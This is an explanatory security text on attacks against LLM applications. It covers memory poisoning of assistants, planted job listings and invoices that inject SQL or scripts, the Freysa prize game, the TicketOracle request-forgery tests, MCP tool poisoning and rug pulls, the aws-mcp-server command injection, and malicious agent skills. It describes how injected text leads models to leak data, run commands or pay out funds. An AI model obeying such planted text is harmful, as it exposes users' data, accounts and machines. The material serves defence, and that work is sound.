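By early 2026, companies were trying to plant memories in other people's assistants, mostly to sell things. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to influence what an assistant remembers. Many were behind buttons for summarising a page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were legitimate businesses in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Free tools let website owners add such buttons with almost no effort.

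The request arrives in the user's name because the user clicked the link, so ranking the user above outside content does not stop it. Microsoft also notes that an assistant that has learned to trust a site may trust comments strangers leave there. But Microsoft counted attempts rather than successful attacks. It found that results varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported techniques no longer worked.

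A more serious case involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which keeps notes about a user's projects in memory files. Cisco found that the agent loaded the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt, the same mistake the hypothetical shop made at the start of this section. The researchers prepared a software project with a hostile installation script. When a user asked Claude Code to set up the project, it offered to install the packages the project needed. Once the user approved, the script ran and rewrote the memory files for every project on the machine. It also kept the memory feature on even if the user had turned it off. When asked afterwards where to store a secret key, the poisoned agent recommended putting it in the program's source files and gave no warning.

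Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an April interview with one of the researchers, describes the method as patched. Anthropic had removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, so the notes no longer have the same authority as the product's own instructions. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, another account by a member of the Cisco team, calls this the right fix for that route and argues that stored context deserves the same scrutiny as credentials.

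Still, the attacker in Cisco's test was already running code on the victim's computer, and could have stolen files or installed ordinary malware. Poisoning the memory also let the attacker stay there and give bad advice through an AI system the user trusted. A flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, required much less access. Spring's *CVE-2026-41713* (2026), a security notice from May, warns that a malicious user's input could be saved in conversation memory, where the model could later misinterpret it. The developers rated the flaw high-severity and released fixed versions.

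Anthropic accepted only part of Cisco's argument. It told the researchers that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine, so scripts running under that account may change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install. This is a common position for programs that run on a person's own computer, but it means that a developer who approves an unfamiliar package also lets whoever wrote it edit the coding agent's memory.

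## Application code that trusts the model's output

The shop's code checks only that a refund request from the model has the right form before passing it to the payment company. A request prompted by a stranger's email would also pass this check, because it would look the same as one based on Dana's email.

In many published attacks, an outsider influences what the model reads, the model writes structured output such as a database query or a web address, and ordinary code passes that output to a sink without checking what it will do there. OWASP lists this failure as improper output handling.

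### Old flaws with a new way in

The flaw in the code that uses the model's output is usually much older than the chatbot. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian examined eight kinds of web vulnerability and concluded that the model usually gives outsiders a way to reach a weakness already in the code, rather than creating a new one.

Singh and colleagues matched OWASP's risks to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. Improper output handling matched two long-standing entries, failing to encode output and rebuilding program objects from untrusted data. "Excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a model unsafe freedom to act, matched missing authentication (no check on who makes a request) and missing authorisation (no check on whether they may make it).

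Developers who would never send the contents of a web form straight to a database sometimes do so with a model's output, probably in part because it looks internal. It comes from a service the company pays for, in a format the developer specified, and the customer's words may no longer be recognisable in it. PortSwigger recommends treating any function the model can call as open to the public, because users can in effect call it through the model.

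In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested 20 open-source agents with a program that writes requests in ordinary language and tracks whether part of a request reaches a sink. They found 34 exploitable flaws. One was in a document search tool that was supposed to check permissions. The tool passed part of the model's argument to a Python function that runs text as code, so anyone who could chat with the agent could run code on its server.

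The team also reviewed 83 sinks where the testing program had found no vulnerability. In four of them, developers had written code that let only certain values through, such as whole numbers. Such a check works however persuasive the attacker's text is, because a whole number cannot contain a command. One of the 83 was vulnerable, but the program had missed it because the agent stored the attacker's text and passed it to the sink only during a second exchange.

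### Database queries

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), Pedro, Carreira and colleagues built a job-listing website with a chatbot that could search its database. They used LangChain, a toolkit for connecting models to other software. For each question, LangChain gave the model a description of the database and asked it for an SQL query. LangChain then ran the query and called the model again to turn the results into an answer. The chatbot's database account could run any command on any table.

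With LangChain's standard prompt, GPT-3.5 wrote whatever query a user asked for, including queries that deleted a table or listed every user's contact details. Two rules added to the prompt, one prohibiting commands that change data and the other limiting users to their own records, each stopped simple attempts but failed against more elaborate ones.

The second rule shows the design flaw. The application put the logged-in user's number in the prompt and relied on the model to limit each query to that number. The model did so until a user claimed to be someone else. The web server had the user's identity from the login, but the database received it only through the model's query.

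An attacker could also manipulate the chatbot without using the chat window, because anyone could post a job and the chatbot read the descriptions when other people asked about vacancies. One planted description made it tell them that there were no jobs. LangChain also offered an agent version that could run several queries for one question. A different description made the agent change another user's email address in the database, which could let the attacker take over the account. In 30 runs of each attack, the false answer about vacancies appeared every time in the simpler version and 60% of the time with the agent.

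Most of the attacks also worked on the other models the team tried, though GPT-4 resisted the one that changed the email address. All these models are now old. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer models in 2026 and had no success.

The model wrote the whole query, so a parameterised query would not have protected this website. The code therefore had to limit what any query could do. Pedro and colleagues gave the chatbot a read-only database account, which blocked every attempt to change data. But the account's permissions applied to whole tables, so one user could still read another's row.

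To close that gap, they wrote a program that rewrites each query before the database runs it. The program replaces each reference to a sensitive table with a selection of only the current user's rows. A query for everyone's email address then returns only the user's own. The rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds on average.

Neither measure stopped the false answer about vacancies, because the query behind it was legitimate. The team used a second model to inspect the query's results for planted instructions. This worked in their tests, but they consider it only a partial defence because an attacker may be able to fool the second model too.

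### Script in a rendered page

The model's reply also reaches a sink when the user's browser displays it. Web pages can contain scripts, small programs that the browser runs with access to much of what the page can use. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script into a page that someone else will view. The standard protection is to encode text from outside by replacing the characters that HTML, the language of web pages, uses for markup. The browser then displays any script in that text as text instead of running it.

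DeepSeek's chat page lacked this protection in 2024. In Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI*, a security researcher describes asking for a list of sample scripts, one of which ran in his browser. A script that users can run only in their own chats is a limited threat, so he looked for a way for a stranger to supply one. DeepSeek let users upload documents for analysis, and in his demonstration, text in an uploaded file led the model to reply with a script that read the user's session token from the browser's storage. Anyone with that token could take over the session. His script only displayed the token, but an attacker's could have sent it elsewhere. He reported the flaw through the app's contact form, and DeepSeek fixed it a day later.

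Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a test that found the same mistake at the company's own business bank, which had introduced a chatbot that could read account data and take actions. Something in the system blocked a well-known form of script but let a less common one through. The testers then hid text in an invoice, and when a user asked the chatbot to add the payee from it, a script ran in the user's banking session. The script could make requests to the bank as that customer, and the testers considered multi-factor authentication the only remaining obstacle to emptying the account.

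Another test used the reference line of a bank transfer, which anyone who knows the recipient's account number can fill in. The European payment system doesn't allow the characters that HTML needs, so a script in the reference would be very unlikely to work on an ordinary banking page. But the model restored the missing characters when it wrote its answer. A check on incoming text therefore cannot replace a check at the sink, because the model may change the text in between.

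The transfer demonstration is weaker evidence than the invoice. The testers were using live banking systems and wanted to limit the number of suspicious transfers, so they repeated some of the instructions in the user's question. They therefore did not show that a reference line could carry out the attack by itself. The bank at first classified the flaw as one that users could exploit only against themselves. It fixed the problem two days after the first report, and in a retest the chatbot's replies appeared to be encoded every time.

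### Output used as a template

Web servers often build pages and emails from templates, which are separate from the prompt templates that applications send to models. A program called a template engine fills the gaps in a template and evaluates any expressions it contains, such as one that adds up the prices in an order. This is safe as long as developers write the templates and outside text only fills the gaps.

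Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a case from Liu and colleagues' research in which an application used the model's reply as the template itself. The template engine, Jinja2, which is common in Python programs, evaluated any expression in the reply, so an attacker who got the model to include a suitable one could run commands on the server. Liu and colleagues note that someone who can run code in an agent's environment may be able to steal the secret key for its model service.

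The code should have kept a fixed template and inserted the reply as a value. The engine would then have printed any expression in the reply as ordinary text. Parameterised queries separate code from data in the same way.

Other places where an application sends a model's output need their own checks. A connector to Amazon's cloud services passed a model's output to the operating system as a command. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also outline, but did not test, an attack on an assistant that writes XML (a structured text format) for an older system. Some XML readers will open any file that a document refers to, so the application should turn that feature off before reading XML written by a model.

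### Records that belong to someone else

The shop's order lookup avoids all these problems because its developers wrote the SQL query and the model supplies only an order number, which cannot contain a script or a command. However, the model can still supply another customer's order number.

An insecure direct object reference is a flaw in which an application accepts the identifier of a record, such as an order number, and returns the record without checking whether the person asking may see it. On an ordinary website, an attacker might exploit it by changing a number in the page's address, while with a chatbot the attacker can simply ask for the record.

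Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite a tester's November 2025 report on a public shopping chatbot with this flaw. The chatbot took an order number from the conversation and passed it to a lookup function. The application didn't check whether the person was logged in or had placed the order, so the chatbot gave out other customers' email addresses and full shipping details. The order numbers followed a predictable pattern, and nothing limited how many a person could look up.

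The code should have compared the customer number in the login session with the one on the order. This check doesn't involve the model, so no conversation can influence it. A limit on lookups would have slowed anyone trying to collect records in bulk, but each successful lookup would still have exposed someone's record.

The security company Tenable (2026) found a similar flaw in Chat AI, a chatbot made by Yuma that several online shops use. The chatbot gave customers' purchases and shipping addresses to anyone who supplied an order number or the customer's email address, even if they had not logged in. Tenable's notice listed no known solution. A missing check in the chatbot can expose customers of every shop that uses it.

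Attackers do not always need to make the model disobey its instructions. Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* describes a test of a company's public chatbot in which every attempt at prompt injection failed. The chatbot then offered to fetch the first 100 entries in a table, and when the tester accepted, it returned 100 rows of sensitive customer data. The company took the chatbot offline the same day. Perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented the leak, because the chatbot was doing the job its developers had given it, using access it should not have had.

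Criminals exploited a missing ownership check on a much larger scale at Meta in 2026. Meta had an AI support assistant for people who were locked out of their Instagram accounts. The criminals asked it to link their own email addresses to other people's accounts, then reset the passwords. SecurityWeek reported that they took over accounts including those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics retailer Sephora. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 affected people, a breach start date of April 17 and a discovery date of May 31. Meta said the true number of people affected might be lower, since some of those who reset passwords may have been the rightful owners.

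Commentators disagreed about how far to blame the AI. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a researcher who compared the assistant to human support staff, whom attackers can also persuade to grant access. Meta wrote in its letter to the Maine authorities that the support tool had "functioned as intended" and that the fault was in separate code, which failed to check that the email address belonged to the account. Willison (2026) thought the case hardly counted as prompt injection and criticised Meta for letting a chatbot skip through the whole account recovery process.

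Meta's explanation that the breach was an ordinary bug fits the evidence, though the company has an obvious interest in presenting it that way. A web form that called the same code would have had the same flaw. A stricter model might have refused some requests, but the code would still have sent a reset link to the wrong person whenever the model complied. The hackers said their method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, which was also outside the model's control. Krebs on Security notes that such authentication can be as simple as a code sent by text message.

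### Business rules left to the model

An ownership check compares two stored values, and most developers would expect to write it in code. They are more likely to put a business rule, such as who qualifies for a refund, in the system prompt, because the model can apply a rule written in plain English to each conversation.

A game in November 2024 showed what can happen when only a system prompt forbids an action. Its creators put an AI agent called Freysa in control of a cryptocurrency fund and challenged the public to talk it into paying out. According to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the game's code, a public system prompt prohibited the model from ever releasing the money, and the model's tool calls determined whether a transfer went ahead. The Decoder reported that players paid for each message, at prices that rose from $10 to $4,500. The Block's *Human player outwits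 Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reported 482 attempts by 195 players before one of them won about $47,000.

The winner convinced the model that the function for releasing the prize, approveTransfer, could also authorise incoming payments. According to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, the winner then offered to donate $100 to the fund. The model called approveTransfer to accept the donation, and the code paid out the entire balance.

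The prompt still contained the rule against releasing money, but under the winner's description of the function, accepting a donation did not break that rule. The rule existed only as text for the model to read, and the code that moved the money never applied it. Text in a prompt can make a tool call less likely, but only code can stop the call from taking effect.

The prompt held in about 99.8% of the 482 attempts, but the one success still lost the fund. Freysa's players also had to pay for each attempt, whereas most support chatbots let people keep trying for free. The game's creators deliberately left the decision to the model, because a check in the code would have made the prize impossible to win.

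Liu and colleagues observe that developers of traditional applications usually enforce security with code that lists what is allowed, while developers of agents tend to write instructions for the model, even where a check in code would work. For example, the developers of TaskWeaver, an agent maintained by Microsoft, prompted its planner to reject requests that contained potential security risks. For 14 of the 34 flaws in their study, the researchers needed prompt injection or similar techniques to get past such instructions or the model's own refusals, and they succeeded each time.

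Some rules need judgement. The shop's code cannot easily tell whether the lid in Dana's photo is cracked, but a model that can read images might do this well. The code would still check the order and the amount, and it could send large refunds to an employee for approval. A customer who fooled the model with a false photo would then get back at most the price of one kettle.

### The TicketOracle experiment

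Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a test website with concert information and reviews, to see how much the choice of model matters when the code has no checks. The site's assistant had one tool, which fetched the page at a web address supplied by the model and returned the text. The tool was supposed to fetch event data, but the code let it fetch any address.

The same server also ran an administrative service that held user records and could delete users and events. This service accepted requests only from programs on the same machine, so an outsider could not contact it directly, but the assistant's tool ran on that machine and could. Security engineers call an attack server-side request forgery when the attacker gets a server to make a request that the attacker could not make. The server becomes a confused deputy.

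The researchers tested five scenarios. In four of them, the attacker used the chat window to make the assistant:

- find out whether a program was listening at a particular point on the server (port probing)
- fetch and reveal user records (data leak)
- delete a record and report the result (state change)
- make a change through an address that returned an empty response (blind request)

In the fifth scenario, the attacker planted text in a concert review, and the assistant read it when an innocent user asked about the concert. The attacker always supplied the target address, so the test did not measure whether a model could find a weakness by itself.

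In April 2026, the researchers ran each scenario ten times on each of seven models. For most scenarios, they counted an attack as successful only if the assistant both fetched the address and repeated the result to the user. For blind requests, they checked the server's log for the request. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of ten. The last column shows the results with a hardened prompt, which listed the permitted addresses and events and told the model to refuse anything else.

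| Model | Port probing | Data leak | State change | Blind request | Planted review | Planted review, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
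| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never complied, while Llama complied in every direct trial. The application was the same each time, so a developer could turn a harmless flaw into a serious one just by switching models. Resistance to one kind of attack was also a poor predictor of resistance to another. Qwen and DeepSeek complied with nearly every direct request but never followed the instructions in the planted review. GPT-oss never revealed user records to an attacker in the chat window but followed the review's instructions half the time.

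The basic prompt did not restrict which addresses the assistant could fetch, so a model that fetched one at a user's direct request broke no stated rule, and its compliance was not necessarily a failure by the model. The hardened prompt added this restriction and stopped all four direct attacks on every model.

The planted review was harder to stop. Under the hardened prompt, it succeeded against Llama in ten of ten trials, up from six, and against GPT-oss in none, down from five. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the same hardening blocked the attack on one model and amplified it on another. But they had also rewritten the review for the hardened test, so that it claimed to add the forbidden address to the permitted list. The attack may therefore have succeeded more often against Llama because the review was better, not because the hardening was harmful. The result shows that Llama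 let a concert review override the developers' list. The researchers write that the list catches forbidden addresses "before the model's reasoning can act on them", but the list was only text in the prompt, and the model had to apply it.

All ten trials of a scenario took place in one conversation, so a score of ten out of ten is much weaker evidence than the same score from ten separate conversations. By the tenth trial, the model could see its first nine answers, and an early refusal or success probably made the next one more likely. Claude's refusals to probe a port shrank from long explanations to nearly single words over the trials. The researchers also did not optimise their attacks against the models that refused, so a zero means that a model resisted these particular texts. Newer models have since superseded the ones they tested.

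The fix does not depend on which model the application uses. The tool should have accepted an event's identifier instead of a web address, and the code should have checked the identifier and built the address from it. The model could then have looked up any concert without controlling where the server sent its request. The administrative service should also have required a login instead of accepting requests from every program on the same machine.

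## Plugins, tools and connectors

The shop's developers wrote all four of the assistant's tools. Many applications also use tools from other companies or strangers, and a user can often add one from a public directory in a few minutes. Suppose the shop adds a parcel tracker made by a small software company so the assistant can tell Dana where her next order is.

### A tool call, step by step

The tracker comes with a description and a list of parameters, which the shop's code adds to the context window along with those of the other tools. This text is the model's only information about the tracker. The model may use the tracker for the wrong questions if the description is vague, and a deceptive description may contain instructions that the model follows.

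When Dana asks about her parcel, the model picks a tool and fills in the arguments. It should pick the tracker and supply only the parcel number. But it may pick another tool, supply someone else's number, or add details the tracker does not need, such as Dana's address and her complaint about the kettle. Any extra details go to the tracker's maker.

If the code runs a tool without checking the arguments, they can do the kinds of damage described in the previous section. The tool's credential determines how far that damage can spread. If the shop's key for the tracker can also redirect parcels, a manipulated request may send Dana's order to another address.

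A tool's result enters the context window and may include a courier's note. The model reads the result just before deciding whether to call another tool, possibly the one for refunds.

The tracker's maker therefore supplies the tool's description at the start of the call, receives data during it, and supplies the result at the end. When the shop used only its own tools, outsiders could write some of the results but none of the descriptions.

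### ChatGPT plugins in 2023

Many people first encountered this arrangement when OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT in March 2023. *LLM Platform Security*, by Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, examined 268 plugins from OpenAI's store that June and July. Each plugin had a manifest, a file with separate descriptions for users and for the model. The travel site Kayak used the same sentence for both, but the format allowed developers to give the model text that users did not see.

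ChatGPT chose a plugin by its description, wrote the request and displayed the answer, while the plugin ran on its developer's server. Users rarely dealt with a plugin directly, except to log in. Plugins could also receive information from ChatGPT that was not in the user's message, such as the user's country and state.

Iqbal and colleagues listed ways that users, plugins and the platform could attack one another. They then read plugins' manifests and interface specifications, and installed the plugins that looked capable of a listed attack. They found many with that potential, which is weaker evidence than catching a plugin stealing data.

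OpenAI required plugins to use encrypted connections and ask for confirmation before changing a user's data, and said it would remove any plugin that changed. The researchers considered these rules insufficient and cited developers' experience that OpenAI did not fully enforce them.

### Hosts, clients and servers

Most of the newer tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. It lets an application use any compatible tool without a custom connector.

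The host is the application the user sees, such as a chat program or code editor. Inside it, a client manages the connection to a server, a separate program that offers tools, documents and ready-made prompts. When they connect, the client requests a list of the server's tools with their descriptions, which the host passes to the model. If the model requests a tool, the client forwards the request, the server carries it out, and the result comes back by the same route.

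A local server runs on the user's computer under the user's identity, usually with access to the user's files. A remote server runs on someone else's computer and needs a login system like any other online service. MCP's first version did not require one, because its designers had local use in mind. Later versions added rules based on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one service limited access to another without handing over a password (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*). The operator of a remote server can still leave authentication out.

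A third-party server is a software dependency, meaning outside code that an application relies on. It can contain ordinary bugs or malware, and attackers can compromise the package it comes in. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, points out that this code runs with the user's credentials, network position and access to the file system.

The server also supplies text to the model. Padilla explains in *Exposed by Design* (2026) that a model reads tool descriptions and server documents as trusted context before it writes the arguments for a tool call. A programmer looking for malware in the server's code could easily overlook a malicious sentence in a tool description because it looks like documentation, while a filter that scans descriptions would miss a bug in the code.

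### Misleading tool descriptions

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions for the model in a tool's description or other metadata. It can work even if the tool never runs, because the host gives the model every description in advance. Text attached to one tool can therefore change how the model uses the others.

In November 2025, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard tested seven applications that connect to MCP servers (*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, 2026). They connected each application to a server with four poisoned tools and made harmless requests, such as adding two numbers. The tools' descriptions were written to make the model read private files, keep a log of the user's other tool calls, show a link with a disguised destination, or download and run a script.

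The code editor Cursor was vulnerable to all four attacks, although it asked for the user's approval before reading the files. Cline, another coding assistant, refused to read the files but ran the script. Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Continue and Gemini CLI blocked the script because their models refused to download it. The interface also provided some protection: text-only programs could not disguise a link, and Continue showed the real address when the user pointed at one.

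None of the seven applications systematically scanned tool descriptions. Most of the protection came from the model and, as with TicketOracle, might disappear if the model changed. The applications ran different models, so it is hard to tell how much of Cursor's poor result was due to Cursor itself. The versions tested are also about a year old.

### Tools that change after approval

A tool's owner can change it after a user has approved it. Security researchers call this a rug pull when the change makes the tool malicious. Huang and colleagues cite a flaw in Cursor, since fixed, that let an attacker run code by changing a server configuration the user had already approved.

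Kraishan looked for such changes in the official public MCP registry, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had at least one silent change, meaning that their description or destination changed but their identifiers did not. For most of these servers, the registry description had changed, and many of the new descriptions were probably just clearer. More seriously, 370 servers had a remote address that moved to a different host under the same server name.

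Kraishan thinks most of those moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry does not record tool descriptions, so a server could poison one without the change appearing in these figures. Half of the servers that changed did so within a day of first publication, so a careful review at installation could be out of date almost immediately.

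Kraishan recommends that clients store a server's host and a fingerprint of its package, and alert the user if either changes. A client could do the same for tool descriptions. That check would not catch a remote server that kept its description but began returning different results.

### One tool's output steering another

A legitimate tool can also deliver hostile text. *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025), by the developer security company Snyk, demonstrates this with an agent that had two MCP servers. Anthropic's server fetched web pages, and an independent developer's server converted pages and files to a simple text format.

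A user asked the agent to fetch a page that contained hidden instructions. The model followed them, calling the converter to read a private file and then the fetching tool to send the contents to the attacker. The user had asked for neither of these calls. The converter had a flaw, since fixed, that let it open any file its server could read, but the fetching tool worked as intended.

A reviewer who examined either tool alone would have missed part of the problem. The fetching tool had no access to private files, and the converter did not need to contact the attacker. Once both were available to the same model, one tool's output could determine the other's input. Natanzi and Tang list this kind of cross-tool confused deputy as a typical weakness of agents.

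Each new tool affects the safety of those already installed. With five tools, there are 20 ordered pairs in which one tool's output could influence the use of another, and with ten there are 90. Most pairs are harmless, but reviewers approve tools individually and can miss the pairs that aren't.

### Whose credentials a tool uses

A tool can reach another system in several ways, and the choice determines what a manipulated model can do there.

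| The tool acts as | In the shop | What a wrong request could reach |
|---|---|---|
| The user | A lookup that carries Dana's own token | Dana's orders |
| The application | Refunds through the shop's merchant credential | Any payment the shop may refund |
| A shared service account | The present order lookup, through one account for all customers | Every customer's orders |

With Dana's own token, a wrong order number produces only a refusal, but with the shared account it reveals a stranger's address. The model itself has the same authority in both cases. A customer who can cause that mistake on purpose gains permissions the shop never gave them, which is privilege escalation.

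Running a tool with the user's own permissions is safer when the user is the attacker, because they gain no new access. It protects much less against indirect injection, which lets a stranger use those permissions.

A remote MCP server often checks the user's login and then holds its own authorisation for that user's account on a service such as GitHub or Slack. Zhou and colleagues found this arrangement in 81 of the 119 servers whose OAuth systems they could test. The server has to keep track of which login belongs to which outside account, and a mistake may let an attacker reach a victim's account through the attacker's own session.

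All 119 servers had at least one security flaw, and the researchers counted 325 in total. The most common kind, found in 96.6% of servers, involved the automatic registration of new client programs. MCP servers offer this because their operators cannot know in advance which applications will connect. The team excluded servers it could not test, so the percentage may not hold for all servers that use OAuth.

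Some servers forward the user's credential to another service, a practice known as token passthrough. The other service then attributes the server's actions to the user, which makes an investigation harder. Kraishan's scan flagged token passthrough in 98 of 14,353 servers.

### Excessive agency

OWASP's term "excessive agency" covers three things that an application can give a model in excess:

- **Functions:** the model has tools, or options within a tool, that its task does not need. A help-page search that can also delete pages is an example.
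- **Permissions:** a tool's credential allows more than the tool is meant to do. The shop's order lookup would have this problem if its database account could also change orders.
- **Autonomy:** the application carries out serious actions without an independent check, such as paying a refund of any size as soon as the model requests it.

Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. If the shop removed every tool except order lookup but left that tool on the shared account, the assistant could still read every customer's records.

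Whether a model has excessive agency depends on its task. A coding assistant may need to run commands on a developer's computer, but a chatbot that answers product questions does not. Excessive agency can also cause damage without an attack, because the application's code carries out a misunderstood request just as it would a malicious one.

### A flaw in an AWS server

In April 2025, Snyk found a flaw in aws-mcp-server, a program that lets an AI assistant manage Amazon's cloud services. The public catalogue of software flaws lists the flaw as CVE-2025-5277. The program is not an Amazon product, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-5277* (2025) lists its vendor as alexei-led, the name of a GitHub account.

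The server offered a tool that took a text command from the model and ran it with Amazon's command-line program. The tool checked how the text began but did not reliably stop another command from running after the permitted one. The server typically ran on the developer's own computer, where an outsider could not contact it directly but might reach it through the model, which also read files from outside.

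In Snyk's demonstration, a developer downloaded a project that an attacker had prepared and opened it in Cursor. One of its files contained disguised instructions to add a command to later calls to the AWS tool. When the developer asked for a list of cloud storage folders, the model wrote a request that began correctly and ended with the attacker's command. Cursor asked for approval, but Snyk expected most people to approve a request that looked like the one they had made. The server then ran both commands on the developer's machine.

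Cursor's model acted on a file from a stranger, the developer approved a command based on how it began, and the server accepted the model's text without checking it. The attacker's command ran with the server's permissions and, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian note, might also have reached cloud data through the developer's Amazon credentials.

The case fits two parts of excessive agency fully and the third partly. The tool accepted nearly any Amazon command, far more than it needed to list folders. The server had permissions on the developer's computer as well as the cloud account. The assistant was not fully autonomous, since the developer had to approve the call, but the approval gave little protection because the developer could not easily judge what the whole command would do.

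The attack worked only if the developer referred directly to the poisoned file. Downloading the project or making a vague request about it was not enough. The maintainer finished fixing the flaw in version 1.3.0, within two days of Snyk's report. The US government's entry for the flaw, NVD's *CVE-2025-5277 Detail* (2025), shows a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, but the score came from Snyk. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation when the entry appeared that May.

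In April 2026, Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) aws-mcp-server AWS CLI Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) reported another flaw, this one in how aws-mcp-server handled its list of allowed commands. The vendor had rejected the report in December, and the notice's only remedy was to restrict use of the program. Other servers have similar problems. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 reported vulnerabilities from 45 open-source servers.

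### Measurements of MCP servers in 2026

Three studies from 2026 looked at large numbers of servers, each in a different way.

| Study | Sample | Method | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | Connected to each server and checked its login requirements | 40.55% offered tools with no authentication |
| Padilla | 640 internet-facing servers found in July, 414 tested | Sent test requests to running servers | 91.8% of those tested lacked OAuth, and 68 vulnerabilities passed a manual check |
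| Kraishan | 14,353 servers from the official registry in August | Searched the source code for risky patterns | 11.1% had a high-severity finding, or about 7.6% after correction for false alarms |

The first two results in the table seem to disagree about logins because they count different things. A server without OAuth may still require a password or a secret key. By Zhou and colleagues' figures, 69.6% of servers lacked OAuth, and this is the figure to compare with Padilla's 91.8%. In one of Padilla's July scans, 106 of 464 servers (23%) required no credential. Padilla blurs this distinction by calling the 91.8% "unauthenticated".

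A missing login matters only if the server gives access to something worth protecting. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records, including names and home addresses. Padilla found 687 tools that required no login and were advertised as able to run operating-system commands. Open access to such commands would be serious on almost any machine, although he identified the tools largely by their names and descriptions.

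Estimates of tool poisoning vary even more. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites an earlier study that reported it in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. Padilla's software flagged 47 of 414 servers (11.4%), but his category included tools that changed during a session, and he had not measured the software's error rate. Kraishan found no cases.

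Kraishan found no overt poisoning in tool descriptions, but the scanner had recovered descriptions from the source code of only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. Kraishan calculates that at most 0.027% of servers could have overt poisoning, based on all 14,353 servers. The same formula applied to the 4,238 repositories gives about 0.09%, which is still low enough that overt poisoning is probably rare in the official registry. The search could not detect disguised instructions, which a serious attacker would be more likely to use.

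Kraishan's study is the most useful of the three on false alarms because it includes a manual check of 294 of the scanner's findings, of which only 56% were correct. For command injection, the kind of flaw in the AWS server, 7 of 42 findings were correct, which reduced the estimated rate from 1.06% of servers to 0.18%. One person did the checking, so these corrections are approximate, but they suggest caution about any study that reports raw scanner results.

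The most common serious problem was ordinary carelessness with network access, such as accepting connections from anywhere or turning authentication off. A project's popularity, measured by GitHub stars, had almost no correlation with its number of findings.

### Downloadable agent skills

An agent skill is a package that teaches an agent to do a particular job, such as preparing a tax form. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), a skill contains a file of instructions, scripts the agent can run, and supporting material. The agent loads these in stages, reading the full instructions only when it needs them. Anthropic published the format as an open standard in 2025, and anyone can offer skills on public marketplaces such as ClawHub.

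Skills make it harder to separate instructions from data. A model should treat an MCP tool's description as information about the tool, but it is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. Training a model to ignore instructions in outside text would make skills useless. Users therefore have to decide whether to trust a skill's author before installing it, often with little information.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) collected 31,132 skills in December 2025, about two months after they appeared in Claude Code. According to *SkillProbe*, 26.1% had at least one vulnerability, and skills with scripts were 2.12 times as likely to have one. High-severity findings appeared in 5.2% of the skills. The researchers left out 7,353 skills whose source had disappeared. Marketplaces may have deleted some of these for being malicious.

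Vulnerable skills are usually just badly written, and malicious ones are much rarer. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started with 98,380 skills and confirmed from their behaviour that 157 (0.16%) were malicious. One actor, who imitated well-known brands, was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious activity. The marketplaces removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them.

Other counts make ClawHub look much worse. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's March 2026 statement that one campaign had planted more than 800 malicious skills there, about 20% of the marketplace. Those figures imply a total of around 4,000 skills, few enough for one determined group to flood. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub by hand. That count treats republished copies as separate skills, but the team did not have time to check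 everything its scanner had flagged, so the true number could be well above 76.

Marketplaces now scan skills automatically. *Context Matters* (2026) notes that these scans flag a high share of skills, which could mean that many are malicious or that many of the flags are false alarms. Scanning for malice also misses excessive agency. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites a comparison of scanners on 67,453 skill versions, which observed that a skill with harmless contents can still be risky if it grants too much authority. In another study it cites, most of 473 popular skills had some configuration in which they would carry out a malicious action. The study searched for such configurations, so its result does not show that most popular skills are dangerous as installed.

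## The model service, its keys and its software dependencies

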